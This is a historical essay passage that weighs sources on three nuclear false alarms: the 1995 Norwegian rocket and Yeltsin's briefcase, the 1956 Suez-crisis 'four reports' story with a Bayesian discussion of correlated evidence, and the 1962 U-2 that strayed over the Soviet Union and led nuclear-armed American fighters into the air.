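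When people write that Yeltsin "activated" his Cheget, they may mean that an alert sounded on it, that he opened it and talked to his generals, or that he used it to send the preliminary command. Of these steps, only the preliminary command changes what the missile forces can physically do. Pikayev believed Yeltsin had activated the case "passively", meaning he opened it and looked at the information but gave no orders.

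Podvig makes the same distinction in his 2025 chapter and adds that the threshold for sending the preliminary command is not very high, because the command does not launch anything. But it does allow a reserve command post to order a launch if the post confirms nuclear explosions and has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Soviet leaders could still have chosen not to respond, and might not have retaliated even against a single nuclear explosion, which they would presumably have taken for an accident. Podvig bases this last point on an interview with Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet missile programme.

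Podvig knows of no account suggesting that anyone sent the preliminary command in 1995. When Devyanin told Hoffman that the command system was "operating in combat mode", he was describing the moment when the briefcases sounded and their holders began to talk, which comes before any decision to send the command.

Some people feared that the decision might not have been Yeltsin's. Sokov wrote his memo because Norway was planning another launch and Western analysts suspected that Russia had a "dead hand", a system that would fire automatically on warning of an attack. If it existed, he reasoned, the world had barely escaped nuclear war in 1995. He found little hard evidence for such a system. Podvig reports that Soviet officials did discuss an automatic mode in the 1980s, but the system would have fired only after confirmed explosions and the loss of the leadership. The idea did not win enough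 support, and the system never operated that way.

### What Yeltsin said, and when

The rocket came down at 9:48 a.m. Moscow time, according to the Los Angeles Times. The public heard nothing until 4:15 p.m., when a military source told Interfax, a Russian news agency, that Russian forces had intercepted a combat missile from northern Europe. The dollar jumped against the German mark, and a Norwegian bank phoned the Andøya range to ask whether it was responsible.

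About 50 minutes later Interfax quoted a second source, in the air defence command, who said officers could see that the missile would land outside Russia as soon as they observed its trajectory. Interfax withdrew its first story, and its deputy director blamed a high-ranking military source, according to The Moscow Times' *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm*. The first story could not have been true, because Russia had no missile defences in the region. Nobody publicly mentioned a briefcase on the first day.

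Yeltsin changed the story on Thursday, 26 January. At the start of a day trip to Lipetsk, south of Moscow, he told Interfax that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time the day before. He said he had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and that they had followed the rocket together from beginning to end.

Yeltsin is the only one of the three men with a briefcase whom these accounts quote as saying he used it. That makes his account important, but much of what he said that day is hard to accept. He could not have followed the flight from the beginning, as he claimed, because an alarm takes time to pass up the chain of command. He also said, according to The Moscow Times, that the military knew within a minute where the rocket had come from and where it would land. If so, there was hardly time for a crisis. He described the rocket as not so big,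 though it was the largest Andøya had ever launched, and suggested that somebody had wanted to test Russia's defences because the media kept calling its army weak.

Reporters were not sure at the time whether the suitcase Yeltsin meant was the nuclear one. A week later, Higgins (1995), in *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, reported that some Western military observers in Moscow thought Yeltsin might have made up the whole story. Higgins did not think that Russia or the world had been in real danger.

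Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, held another of the three briefcases. He boasted that three stations had tracked the rocket, but he does not mention a briefcase in the remarks that Higgins quotes. His claim supports the idea that another radar followed the rocket after it left Olenegorsk's view. That radar was probably the one at Pechora, because a 2014 article about that station in the Defence Ministry's newspaper listed the Norwegian rocket among the crew's exceptional tasks.

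### Hoffman's witnesses and Pry's book

Hoffman's 1998 report gives the most detailed version of the alarming account. He wrote that the incident may have produced "some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age", though he acknowledged little was known about what Yeltsin had said. Some of his sources could have known much more than others.

The best-placed witness was Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the Russian radar forces. Shortly after the event, he recalled that a duty officer had reported a ballistic missile rising from Norwegian territory, and that nobody knew what kind it was or what its target might be. He called the morning an unscheduled training exercise and said that everyone had been under stress. He also said that on the best trajectory the rocket could have flown 3,500 km, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is about 1,850 km from Andøya, so the rocket could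 have reached it even if he overestimated its range. His first-hand account confirms that the alarm reached the radar forces' command and that officers there took it seriously.

Hoffman relied mainly on Devyanin for the steps above that. Devyanin said the radar operators remembered Mathias Rust, the German who flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square. They feared a reprimand if they sent up a false alarm, but they knew that a missile from that position could hit the submarine bases on the Kola peninsula within five or six minutes. They decided to report an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty then decided it was better to pass the alert on than to take the blame for a disaster.

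Devyanin knew better than almost anyone what the system would do with such an alert, but it is less clear how he knew what people had thought and done that morning. He may have talked to the officers or seen the system's records, but Hoffman mentions neither. He was speaking three years after Yeltsin's statement, so he may have learned of Yeltsin's part in the story from the news.

Hoffman also reported a heightened level of alert throughout the Russian strategic forces, citing testimony to Congress and other sources. The testimony he quotes, from the former CIA director James Woolsey in 1996, is much milder. Woolsey spoke of "some sort of" alert that was not a full one, and of "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". He had left the CIA earlier in January 1995, before the launch. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, went further and told Hoffman that the forces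 had received a signal to increase their readiness. But Sokov had written five months earlier that the alert reportedly did not even reach the launch crews. Both could be right if the signal stopped at a headquarters, but neither man named a source.

Later retellings made this part more dramatic. US European Command (EUCOM) wrote in a history feature that submarine commanders received orders to prepare for nuclear retaliation, and Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a US Missile* includes much the same detail. Neither names a witness. EUCOM at least warned that reports differ greatly on whether Yeltsin came close to authorising an attack.

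Peter Pry, a former CIA official, made the strongest claim in his 1999 book *War Scare*, where he called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", because a leader had opened his briefcase in earnest when he could have ordered a launch at once. Hoffman had already quoted that judgement from the forthcoming book, so the newspaper report and the book are not independent sources for it. At least part of Pry's account also comes from Yeltsin. The Nuclear Museum in the United States cites page 229 of the book for a Yeltsin quotation about following the missile from beginning to end, which is his Interfax statement in a slightly different translation.

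From there the story passed into reference works. *Strategic Command and Control*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, presents Devyanin's chain of alerts as fact and calls the episode a major malfunction of the warning system, although the radar had detected a real rocket. Chatham House, a British policy institute, counts 1995 among "previous cases of near nuclear use". This repetition makes the alarming account look much better supported than it is.

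### Eight minutes out of ten

Many versions add that Yeltsin had ten minutes to decide and that eight had already passed. The eight minutes appear as early as November 1997, when Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) wrote in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* that senior officers recognised the rocket as harmless after about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for responding to an attack. They gave no source for either statement. Blair had excellent contacts in the Russian command system, so the figure may come from someone who knew, but a reader cannot check it.

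They wrote that Russian procedures required a response in under 15 minutes, including detection, the decision and the transmission of the order. They did not mention ten minutes either. Their article also has a minute-by-minute timeline in which the president orders a launch and a Russian warhead destroys Washington. They marked where the fictional part begins, but a hurried reader could easily mistake some of the fiction for history.

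The other parts of the story followed within months. In February 1998, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1998), the CBS programme *60 Minutes* claimed that Yeltsin and his aides had been barely two minutes from ordering a strike. In March Hoffman wrote that a Russian president who wants to fire before enemy missiles land has about eight minutes to decide. Blair and colleagues use eight minutes differently, as the time officers needed to decide that the rocket was harmless. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (1998) repeated their version in May.

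The ten-minute figure probably came from adding the eight minutes that had passed to the two that supposedly remained, though nobody has documented this step. By the time of an NTI fact sheet, the story included a ten-minute decision deadline, an all-clear two minutes before it, and advisers telling Yeltsin that Russia was under attack. The fact sheet also dates the launch to June, which suggests that it was based on other retellings.

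Other estimates of how long the alarm lasted vary widely. Yeltsin claimed that the military understood what the rocket was within a minute. Forden and colleagues write that Russian leaders followed it for about ten minutes. In 2020 the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* cited people present at the time who remembered a crisis of around half an hour, which is longer than the rocket was in the air.

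Even if the eight minutes are right, the claim that Russia was two minutes from launching is mistaken, because missiles do not fire when the time runs out. If Yeltsin had said nothing for another two minutes, Russia would only have lost the option of launching on warning, which according to Podvig was not the normal plan anyway.

### The sceptics' case

Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a Defence Ministry research institute, told Hoffman that he saw no danger in the incident, "none at all". He argued that no leader would order a launch even on a warning of a massive attack, let alone because of one missile. Dvorkin was giving an opinion about how leaders behave and did not say what had happened that morning. His post also gave him a reason to reassure foreigners.

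The main accounts compare as follows.

| Who | When | How he could know | Did an alert reach Yeltsin's briefcase that day? | Was a launch close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeltsin | January 1995 | Held the briefcase | Yes | Did not suggest it |
| Sokov | October 1997 | Former diplomat | Yes, automatically | Alert ended within minutes |
| Devyanin | March 1998 | Designed the briefcase | Yes | No view quoted |
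| Dvorkin | March 1998 | Headed a military institute | No view quoted | No |
| Pikayev | Late 1990s | Studied the warning system in 1997 | Yes, but only "passively" | No |
| Pry | 1999 | Former CIA official | Yes | Yes |
| Podvig | 2025 | Independent analyst with Russian sources | Probably not | No |

Five of the seven thought an alert had reached the briefcase, but only Pry concluded a launch was close. Pikayev thought a mistake would have been more likely if the radar had detected, say, five missiles heading for Russia.

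Podvig is the only one of the seven who doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and his view has changed over time. In January 2005, he wrote in the PONARS Eurasia policy memo *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain before officers identified the rocket. He already believed that others had seriously exaggerated the danger. In 2020, he told Russia Matters that the alarm was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin and had probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army. He rated the incident three out of ten because the system would not launch anything in response to a single missile. In 2025, he wrote that the information had apparently reached some command centre in Moscow.

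In his 2025 chapter, Podvig gives two reasons for doubting Yeltsin. One is that no disinterested source with real knowledge of the system has confirmed that the briefcases were active that day. He cites a study by Benoît Pelopidas based on an oral history workshop held twenty years after the launch. Podvig's point is fair, but people who run a secret system often keep quiet. He does not discuss Devyanin, who claimed that all three briefcases had sounded. Perhaps he does not regard the designer as disinterested.

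The other reason is that someone may have demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin on the day after the launch. Podvig called this theory quite plausible in 2020, and in 2025 he wrote that there was some evidence for it. His note cites a message that Blair sent him in January 2014. Blair had helped to spread the alarming account in 1997, but his message is evidence against its central scene. Podvig does not quote the message or explain how Blair knew.

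The timing is possible but tight. Yeltsin made his statement the day after the launch, at the start of his trip to Lipetsk, so the demonstration would have had to happen that morning or on the way. He would also have had to misdate it, by accident or on purpose, because he said he had used the suitcase "yesterday".

Earlier false alarms show that a warning could reach the top of the military without involving the country's leader. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing his equipment to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer generated an alarm of a Chinese missile attack, which reached the General Staff's central command post. Officers at the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody activated the procedure for retaliation. This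 precedent is limited because the Cheget briefcases did not enter service until 1985, so an automatic alert could not have reached one in 1978.

This evidence firmly establishes that the alarm reached the radar forces' command. The alarm probably went on to a command centre in Moscow, but it is unclear whether it reached Yeltsin's briefcase that morning. Yeltsin said that it did, and Devyanin's account supports him, but Yeltsin was unreliable about other details and Devyanin may have been repeating him. Podvig's doubts are reasonable, though his best evidence is a private message.

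The case for a near launch is much weaker, because none of these accounts names a witness who heard anyone propose firing. In a 2013 book, the American arms control advocate Joseph Cirincione wrote that "we believe" senior officers advised Yeltsin to launch. The extract that Russia Matters quotes gives no source for that belief.

### Who gained from the story

Russian newspapers suspected political motives from the start. On 27 January 1995 Veronika Kutsilo wrote in the business daily *Kommersant* that the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's image as a military superpower, and that the rocket gave Moscow a chance to hit back with propaganda. She suggested that Yeltsin may have mentioned his half-forgotten briefcase on purpose, to bring Western critics of the Russian army to their senses. Yeltsin's praise for the armed forces and his complaints about media talk of a weak army fit this reading.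 Moscow made no formal protest to Norway, and diplomats told *The Moscow Times* that Yeltsin might have been playing up the incident for domestic political purposes.

Viktor Litovkin offered a different motive in *Izvestia* in August 1997. His sources told him of a 1995 proposal to place missile defence under the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces. The incident gave the officers who would have lost control a chance to show Yeltsin their importance and delay the change. The false report of a shoot-down would have served the same purpose, because it credited Russian defences with a success they could not have had. But the Strategic Missile Forces did take over parts of the warning system between 1997 and 1999, so Litovkin's sources may have been taking sides in an ongoing dispute. He also quoted an officer who said that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, the largest island of Svalbard,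 and that the crew did not need to take any extraordinary action.

Americans also used the incident in policy arguments. Blair and colleagues opened their article with it to argue that both countries should take their missiles off high alert. Senator Pat Roberts reprinted Hoffman's report while urging caution before a debate on enlarging NATO.

None of this proves that anyone invented the briefcase alert. A real alert would have served Yeltsin's purposes as well as a staged one, and the officers who wanted to keep control of the warning system needed only the radar track, which was genuine. The motives better explain why a military source called Interfax with a false story and why Yeltsin spoke so freely about a secret system the next day. In 2014 the Defence Ministry's newspaper still counted the outcome as a success. Its writer claimed that the launch had put the world at risk of a nuclear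 exchange, but added that it had restored trust in the armed forces and that this was what mattered most at the time.

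## How separate reports seemed to show a Soviet offensive in 1956

The 1995 alarm began with one object on one radar, but the 1956 alarm is usually said to have come from four reports that American officers received on a single night, 5 November, during the Suez crisis. None would have meant much alone, but together they seemed to show that the Soviet Union was starting an offensive. A White House aide reportedly feared that they would trigger NATO's plan for nuclear war. Later writers give a harmless explanation for each report. The crisis was real and American forces did raise their readiness, but the story of the four reports is poorly sourced, and at least one of the harmless explanations is wrong.

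### The crisis on 5 and 6 November

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France. On 4 November, Soviet forces launched a full invasion of Hungary to crush a revolution. They were still fighting there the next day, when British and French paratroopers dropped on Port Said, at the canal's northern end.

Also on 5 November, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Britain, France, Israel and the United States. *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026), which draws on newly declassified American records, quotes the letters to London and Paris. Bulganin asked what position Britain would be in if stronger states attacked it, and suggested that Britain and France would call off their operation if someone used "rocket weapons" against them. He did not explicitly say that Moscow would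 do so, but he promised to "crush the aggressors by the use of force". He proposed to President Eisenhower that American and Soviet forces stop the fighting together. That letter reached Washington at 2:03 p.m., according to *Anglo-French Assault On the Canal Zone; the Threat of Soviet Intervention*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

Eisenhower told a small group of officials that the Soviet leaders were "scared and furious", and compared their state of mind to Hitler's in his last days. His ambassador in Moscow doubted that they would deliberately start a world war. The next day the CIA agreed that the Soviet leaders wanted to avoid one. It estimated the new Soviet missile's range at 800 nautical miles (about 1,500 km), enough to reach Britain and France only from bases in Eastern Europe. But the Soviet Union could carry out a nuclear threat without missiles. Maloney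 writes that a division of Tu-16 bombers in Ukraine was already on alert with nuclear weapons, and that American intelligence did not know this.

By the evening of 5 November, American officials therefore had good reason to expect some Soviet move. Anyone who received an ambiguous report that night would have read it with Bulganin's letters in mind.

### Where the four reports come from

The best-known version comes from Alan Phillips, a campaigner for abolishing nuclear weapons, whose list of twenty mishaps is on the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's website. He wrote it about forty years after the crisis and cites no source for the 1956 entry. The story probably goes back to Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, which was not published until 1983.

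| Report | Explanation on Phillips's list |
|---|---|
| Unidentified aircraft over Turkey, with the Turkish air force on alert | A flight of swans |
| 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | A much smaller, routine escort for Syria's president, on his way home from Moscow |
| A British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria | Mechanical problems forced it down |
| The Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles, the Turkish strait between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean | Scheduled exercises |

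Phillips writes that the reports reached the American military headquarters in Europe. In some later versions, NORAD receives them, but the United States and Canada did not set up NORAD until 1957. The mistake shows that people have repeated the story from list to list with little checking, though it does not show that the reports were invented.

### The Canberra and the MiGs

The Canberra incident is the easiest of the four to check, and the alarming report of it was correct. Syrian Meteor fighters, not mechanical trouble, brought down the aircraft during a reconnaissance flight from Iraq to Cyprus. Maloney explains this in a note that relies on a detailed history of the air war.

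American intelligence got some of the details wrong. The president's intelligence bulletin of 7 November carried reports that MiG-15s had shot down two Canberras, and that the MiGs were Egyptian and had moved to Syria. The type of aircraft mattered because the MiG was Soviet. An officer who heard that MiGs had destroyed a British aircraft over Syria might suspect Soviet pilots, but he would have had much less reason to if he had heard that Syrians had done it in British-built Meteors.

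The report of MiGs over Syria also had some basis, though probably not the one Phillips describes. The Syrian president, Shukri al-Quwatli, was on a state visit to the Soviet Union on 2 November, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The American magazine Time reported that month that Soviet fighters had escorted his flight to the Crimea. But they could hardly have escorted him all the way home, since the direct route to Damascus crosses Turkey, a NATO member. Any escort over Syria was more likely Syrian.

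Time gave a different explanation. It said that alarm over reports of Soviet MiGs landing in Syria faded within hours, once intelligence officers concluded that Egypt had flown its own Soviet-made planes there to save them from British and French bombing. The president's bulletin also placed Egyptian MiGs in Syria, so this explanation has better support than the escort explanation.

A second alarm followed midweek, when Israeli intelligence reported that 24 MiG-17s with Russian crews had landed in Syria, along with transports carrying technicians and radar. Neither Time nor Maloney mentions a hundred MiGs. Time also dates the alarm later than Phillips does, after Britain and France agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November.

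### The fleet and the swans

American officials worried about the Soviet fleet. On 9 November the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told a group from Congress that Moscow was ready to make a show of force with ships from the Black Sea. The Turkish government denied that the Soviet Union had asked to send any through the straits. Turkey was in the best position to know, because under the Montreux Convention of 1936 a state must notify it before sending warships through. Maloney reports the denial in a note, yet he later writes that there were "no more demands" for passage, which implies that there had been some. The scheduled exercises that Phillips cites would be an innocent reason for the fleet to move, but he does not make clear whether any ships entered the Dardanelles.

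The swan story has the weakest support. Maloney does not mention it, although he went through the president's daily bulletins for these weeks. His silence is only slight evidence against the story, since a false radar contact that officers explained within the hour would not normally have reached the president. The story is also plausible, because swans winter in Turkey and radar detects birds.

Speed makes the mistake harder to explain. A swan flying at perhaps 80 km/h covers about 1.3 km in a minute, while a jet fighter at 900 km/h covers 15 km. A radar crew that followed the flock for even a few minutes should have noticed the difference. The mistake is still possible if the crew tracked the flock only briefly or passed on the first report before checking it.

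The Turkish alert does appear in the records, but with a different date and cause. On 18 November, Eisenhower's briefers told him that Turkey had put its entire air force on standby. They linked the alert to Syria, where pro-Soviet officers had just defeated a right-wing coup attempt.

The dates don't fit Phillips's version well. The Canberra's loss appears in a bulletin of 7 November, the worry about the fleet on the 9th and the Turkish alert on the 18th. Earlier versions of the same reports may have reached a headquarters in Europe on the night of the 5th without appearing in these records. But it seems more likely that someone compressed about two weeks of alarms into one night, perhaps from memory.

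The same records contain other alarms that would have suited the list equally well. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, told Eisenhower that two "unmistakably Russian" planes had attacked British air facilities. British air defences on Cyprus also detected a large unidentified jet and took it for a Soviet aircraft because it outperformed the MiG-15. Nobody has given either report a simple innocent explanation.

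### Goodpaster and NATO's nuclear plan

Phillips writes that Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, reportedly feared the four events might trigger NATO's plan for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but he does not say who reported this. He also calls Goodpaster a general, but Goodpaster was still a colonel when he gave the president an intelligence briefing on 13 November, according to MacArthur's *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State* (1956). The later rank suggests that the story comes from someone's later recollection, which may still be right about the fear.

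Goodpaster drafted the records of the president's conferences at 10:20 a.m. and 5 p.m. on 5 November and at 8:37 a.m. on 6 November. Phillips cites none of these records. Goodpaster also attended the meeting at 12:33 p.m. on 6 November at which Eisenhower decided what American forces should do. The Office of the Historian notes that nobody has found a memorandum of that meeting at the Eisenhower Library.

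The minutes of another meeting suggest that Bulganin's letters were what worried Washington that evening. The heads of the American intelligence agencies held a special meeting on 5 November, and the CIA's *Minutes of Meeting Held in IAC Conference Room* (1956) gives the letters as the reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, gave the same reason when they warned all commands the next day.

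It is also unclear how the four reports could have set off the plan. Two of them concerned Syria, which was outside NATO. Time reports that the White House had told London and Paris not to count on NATO's guarantee in the Middle East or Cyprus while they kept using force. The other two reports, of aircraft over Turkey and a fleet in the Dardanelles, involved a NATO member's territory, but neither described an attack on it.

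The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, still held the nuclear cores that the bombs needed to produce a nuclear explosion. Under a 1956 agreement, the commission could release complete weapons to the military without higher approval if a senior commander declared a "Defense Emergency". One criterion was a confirmed major attack by the Soviet bloc on American or allied forces overseas. So a commander who believed that Soviet pilots were attacking the British on a large scale could perhaps have moved the weapons out of civilian hands on his own authority. Using them still required a separate message from the president. Goodpaster may have had an early step like this in mind, if he voiced the fear at all.

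### What American forces did

On 6 November the Joint Chiefs recommended 13 readiness measures, by Maloney's count. They wanted to put continental air defences on higher alert, send two aircraft carriers with nuclear weapons to the mid-Atlantic, send anti-submarine forces to sea, and move an air task force to Adana in southern Turkey. Maloney writes that Eisenhower approved everything except deploying tanker aircraft from Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force. According to the Office of the Historian, he also put off deciding whether to recall all personnel from leave.

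The command's main bomber, the B-47, needed refuelling in the air to reach most targets in the Soviet Union and return. The United States would therefore send tankers to northern bases before an attack, and Soviet intelligence could be expected to notice such a move. On 31 October Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, had asked to disperse them, and the Air Force chief had refused. Maloney thinks Eisenhower was holding the bomber force back to use as leverage later.

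The Joint Chiefs were also restrained in their warning to all commands. They described "a very disturbed situation in Moscow" and asked for special vigilance, but said they did not intend a general alert. The next day the Air Force chief told his commander in Europe to be extremely careful not to alarm other governments with his preparations.

If the four reports influenced American forces at all, they probably did so on 7 November, the day with the thinnest records. The president's bulletin for that day is still partly secret. Historians know one message from the Joint Chiefs to LeMay only by its title, "Improve State of Readiness". Maloney suggests Eden's claim about Russian planes as one possible cause of the message.

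On 14 November the Joint Chiefs sent the tankers after all, to Labrador, Newfoundland and Greenland, and raised the readiness of the bombers. The defence secretary had approved the decision, but no available document shows that Eisenhower did. Five days later more than 20 Soviet bombers flew from Moscow far into the Arctic. On 29 November, 72 B-47s took off in an operation called Road Block, which sent a stream of bombers north towards the Arctic before they turned back over Canada. About half carried nuclear bombs, though most or all of these lacked their cores.

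Maloney reads these flights as deliberate messages between the two governments, and Road Block as the American reply to the Soviet flight. But Road Block cannot have begun as a reply, because on 8 November, eleven days before the Soviet bombers flew, the Air Force had already asked for permission to cross Canada and given 29 and 30 November as the planned dates. American leaders may still have let it go ahead because it had become a useful reply. Maloney also acknowledges that nothing in the memoirs of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, shows that he received the message. On 8 December the Joint Chiefs ordered the bomber force back to normal readiness.

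### Why four reports can be worth no more than one

The story of the four reports is still useful as an example, even if nobody received them all on one night. Suppose an officer gives each report a likelihood ratio of 3, so that any one of them alone would triple the odds of a Soviet attack. If the reports are independent, Bayes's rule allows him to multiply the ratios:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

The first section assumed prior odds of 1 to 500 for an attack in a severe crisis. Together, the four weak hints raise those odds to 81 to 500, a probability of about 14 per cent.

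Now suppose that a single tense situation produces all four. On a tense night each report arrives with probability 0.6, whether or not an attack is coming, and on a calm night none arrives. The night before an attack is always tense, and so is one other night in three. The likelihood ratio of one report is then

0.6 ÷ (⅓ × 0.6) = 3

as before. But the ratio of all four together is

0.6⁴ ÷ (⅓ × 0.6⁴) = 3

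In this model, the first report shows that the night is tense, and the other three add no further evidence. Officers already knew on 5 November 1956 that the night was tense, so the four reports together would have had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they would not have been evidence of an attack.

That is an extreme case, since a real offensive would presumably make such reports somewhat more likely even on a tense night. If each report has a probability of 0.6 with an attack coming and 0.5 without one, the four together have a ratio of (0.6 ÷ 0.5)⁴, or about 2. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 500 by 2 gives a probability of attack of about 0.4 per cent. Those prior odds already allow for the tension, so an officer who multiplied them by 81 instead would have counted it twice.

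The 1956 reports had several such connections. British bombing drove Egyptian MiGs to Syria, and the same war gave the Royal Air Force a reason to fly reconnaissance aircraft over Syria. Once intelligence officers believed that MiGs were there, they could readily blame them for the lost Canberra, so the first report may have influenced how they interpreted the second. Phillips lists the Turkish alert in the same report as the unidentified aircraft, and the alert may have been a response to them. Even the report caused by swans was not entirely separate, because a radar crew that expects Soviet aircraft is more likely to report a flock of birds as an aircraft.

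Phillips also describes how a response to a false alarm could make it seem real. One side might raise its readiness while it checks the warning, and the other side might see this and react. The first side would then take that reaction as confirmation, although its own precautions had caused it.

Phillips's entry for 24 November 1961 is a simpler example of the same error. Strategic Air Command's headquarters lost all contact with NORAD and with the radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles. The lines were supposed to follow independent routes, but they all passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. It seemed to the command that either an enemy had cut the lines or they had all failed by coincidence. It alerted its bases, and bomber crews started their engines. The crew of a B-52 flying near Thule, the radar site in Greenland, then contacted the station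 directly and reported by radio that no attack had taken place.

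## How a lost U-2 brought nuclear-armed fighters into the air in 1962

On Saturday 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby of the US Air Force got lost near the North Pole in a U-2, a high-flying reconnaissance plane, and flew about 300 miles (480 km) into the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, although his mission posed no threat, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect him. Historians have much better records of that day than of the night of 5 November 1956.

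The fullest account is by Dobbs (2008), a Washington Post reporter who interviewed U-2 pilots and headquarters staff, read Maultsby's unpublished journals and found two charts of the route in American archives. When he published it, the Air Force had still not released its own inquiry.

### A wrong turn at the pole

Maultsby's mission, which was unrelated to Cuba, was to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. U-2s from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska flew to the pole and caught the drifting dust on filter paper. According to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, an excerpt from a book by David Ramseur, the base had already flown 42 of these missions that month, and only six had found anything. Dobbs writes that nobody at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the flights, had considered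 suspending them during the crisis.

North of the Alaskan coast, Maultsby had no radio beacons, and his compass was useless so close to the pole. He steered by the stars, using a sextant and charts that showed where the brightest ones should appear at each stage of the flight. The aurora made it hard to tell one star from another. He considered his last few readings "highly suspect", but he kept going until he thought he had reached the pole, and then turned round.

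Every direction from the pole is south, so a pilot who leaves it on the wrong heading flies south on the wrong side of the Arctic. Maultsby should have returned over Barter Island, off northern Alaska. Instead he reached land in Chukotka, the Soviet region facing Alaska, and the first fighters sent after him came from Pevek, on its northern coast. Pevek and Barter Island are about 46 degrees of longitude apart. If he did turn at the pole, his heading was off by roughly that much, and he was more than 1,000 miles off course by the time he reached the coast.

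The main times, all in Washington time, come from Dobbs and from the National Security Archive (2008), which published some of his documents.

| Time on 27 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | Maultsby takes off from Eielson |
| 11:50 a.m. | He is due to land there |
| 11:56 a.m. | Soviet MiG fighters take off from Pevek |
| 11:59 a.m. | He enters Soviet airspace |
| 12:29 p.m. | MiGs from Anadyr, further south, try to intercept him |
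| About 12:30 p.m. | The head of Strategic Air Command hears that he is off course |
| 1:28 p.m. | Maultsby shuts down his engine |
| 1:41 p.m. | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learns of the flight |
| 1:45 p.m. | President Kennedy learns of it |
| 2:25 p.m. | Maultsby lands at Kotzebue, in western Alaska |

Navigators on the ground and in a rescue plane worked out Maultsby's mistake from the stars and the sunrise. He radioed that he could see the constellation Orion close to the nose of his plane, which suggested that he was flying south. At Eielson, Fred Okimoto, the navigator who had planned his route, noticed the first light of dawn and asked whether Maultsby could see it too, but he could not. Pevek is more than 40 degrees of longitude west of Eielson, so dawn arrives there nearly three hours later. *A U-2 Spyplane Went Missing Over the North Pole*, a National Interest article that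 follows a book by two other writers, says instead that the rescue plane's crew noticed the sunrise. In both versions, the navigators concluded that he was far west of his route.

Okimoto told Maultsby to turn left until Orion was off his right wingtip, which would point him east. The radio signal from Alaska was fading by then. Maultsby realised where he was when he picked up a station ahead of him playing balalaika music, and he turned until it was behind him.

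He had enough fuel for nine hours and forty minutes, and the planned flight took seven hours and fifty. With 12 minutes of fuel left, he switched off the engine and glided. Dobbs puts him over the Bering Strait at that moment, between Chukotka and Alaska, which fits the 200-mile limit that ArcticToday gives for a U-2's glide. ArcticToday places him hundreds of miles inside the Soviet Union, but this cannot be right, because even the eastern tip of Chukotka is about 200 miles from Kotzebue.

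### Fighters from both sides

The MiGs could not reach him because they could climb only to about 60,000 feet (18 km), in short bursts, and the U-2 was 10,000 feet higher. The Pevek group followed him for 300 miles until they ran short of fuel, and fighters from Anadyr took over as he turned towards Alaska.

Strategic Air Command then asked the Alaskan Air Command for help. Two F-102 interceptors took off from Galena, in western Alaska, to guide Maultsby home and, according to HistoryNet, to keep the MiGs out of American airspace.

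The F-102s carried nuclear weapons because of a decision made several days earlier for a different purpose. American forces grade their readiness on the DEFCON scale, from 5 in peacetime to 1 for war. When the alert level rose that week, ground crews at Galena replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with the GAR-11, a nuclear version of the Falcon air-to-air missile, as standard procedure required. ArcticToday says this happened at DEFCON 3. The National Interest says American forces worldwide were at DEFCON 2, but that is probably a mistake, since Dobbs mentions that level only for Strategic Air Command.

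The alert also put nuclear weapons on aircraft outside Galena. On 22 October, Pacific Command had loaded them onto its quick-reaction planes and made the planes ready for immediate launch, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris, 2012).

The weapons swap at Galena made sense if the next aircraft to cross the strait were going to be Soviet bombers, because a nuclear missile can destroy a bomber without hitting it. According to ArcticToday, the GAR-11 could destroy everything within half a mile. But the pilots' task that day was to escort a lost plane, and nobody changed the weapons back first.

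Within about two hours, a navigation error had led to two pilots carrying nuclear missiles towards Soviet fighters. No political leader had ordered their flight or yet knew about it.

### What could have stopped a pilot from firing

Dobbs writes that officially only the president could authorise the use of these missiles. In practice, an F-102 pilot could launch one by pressing a few buttons, and nobody could overrule him because he was alone in the cockpit.

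The weapons had safety features. *Nuclear Armament*, a history Ray wrote for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, explains that a full nuclear explosion required someone to carry out several separate steps in the right order. The aircraft also had separate launching circuits and switches with "arm" and "safe" positions. These features guarded against faults and slips, such as a short circuit or a technician touching the wrong part, but they could not stop a pilot who intended to fire, because he worked the switches himself.

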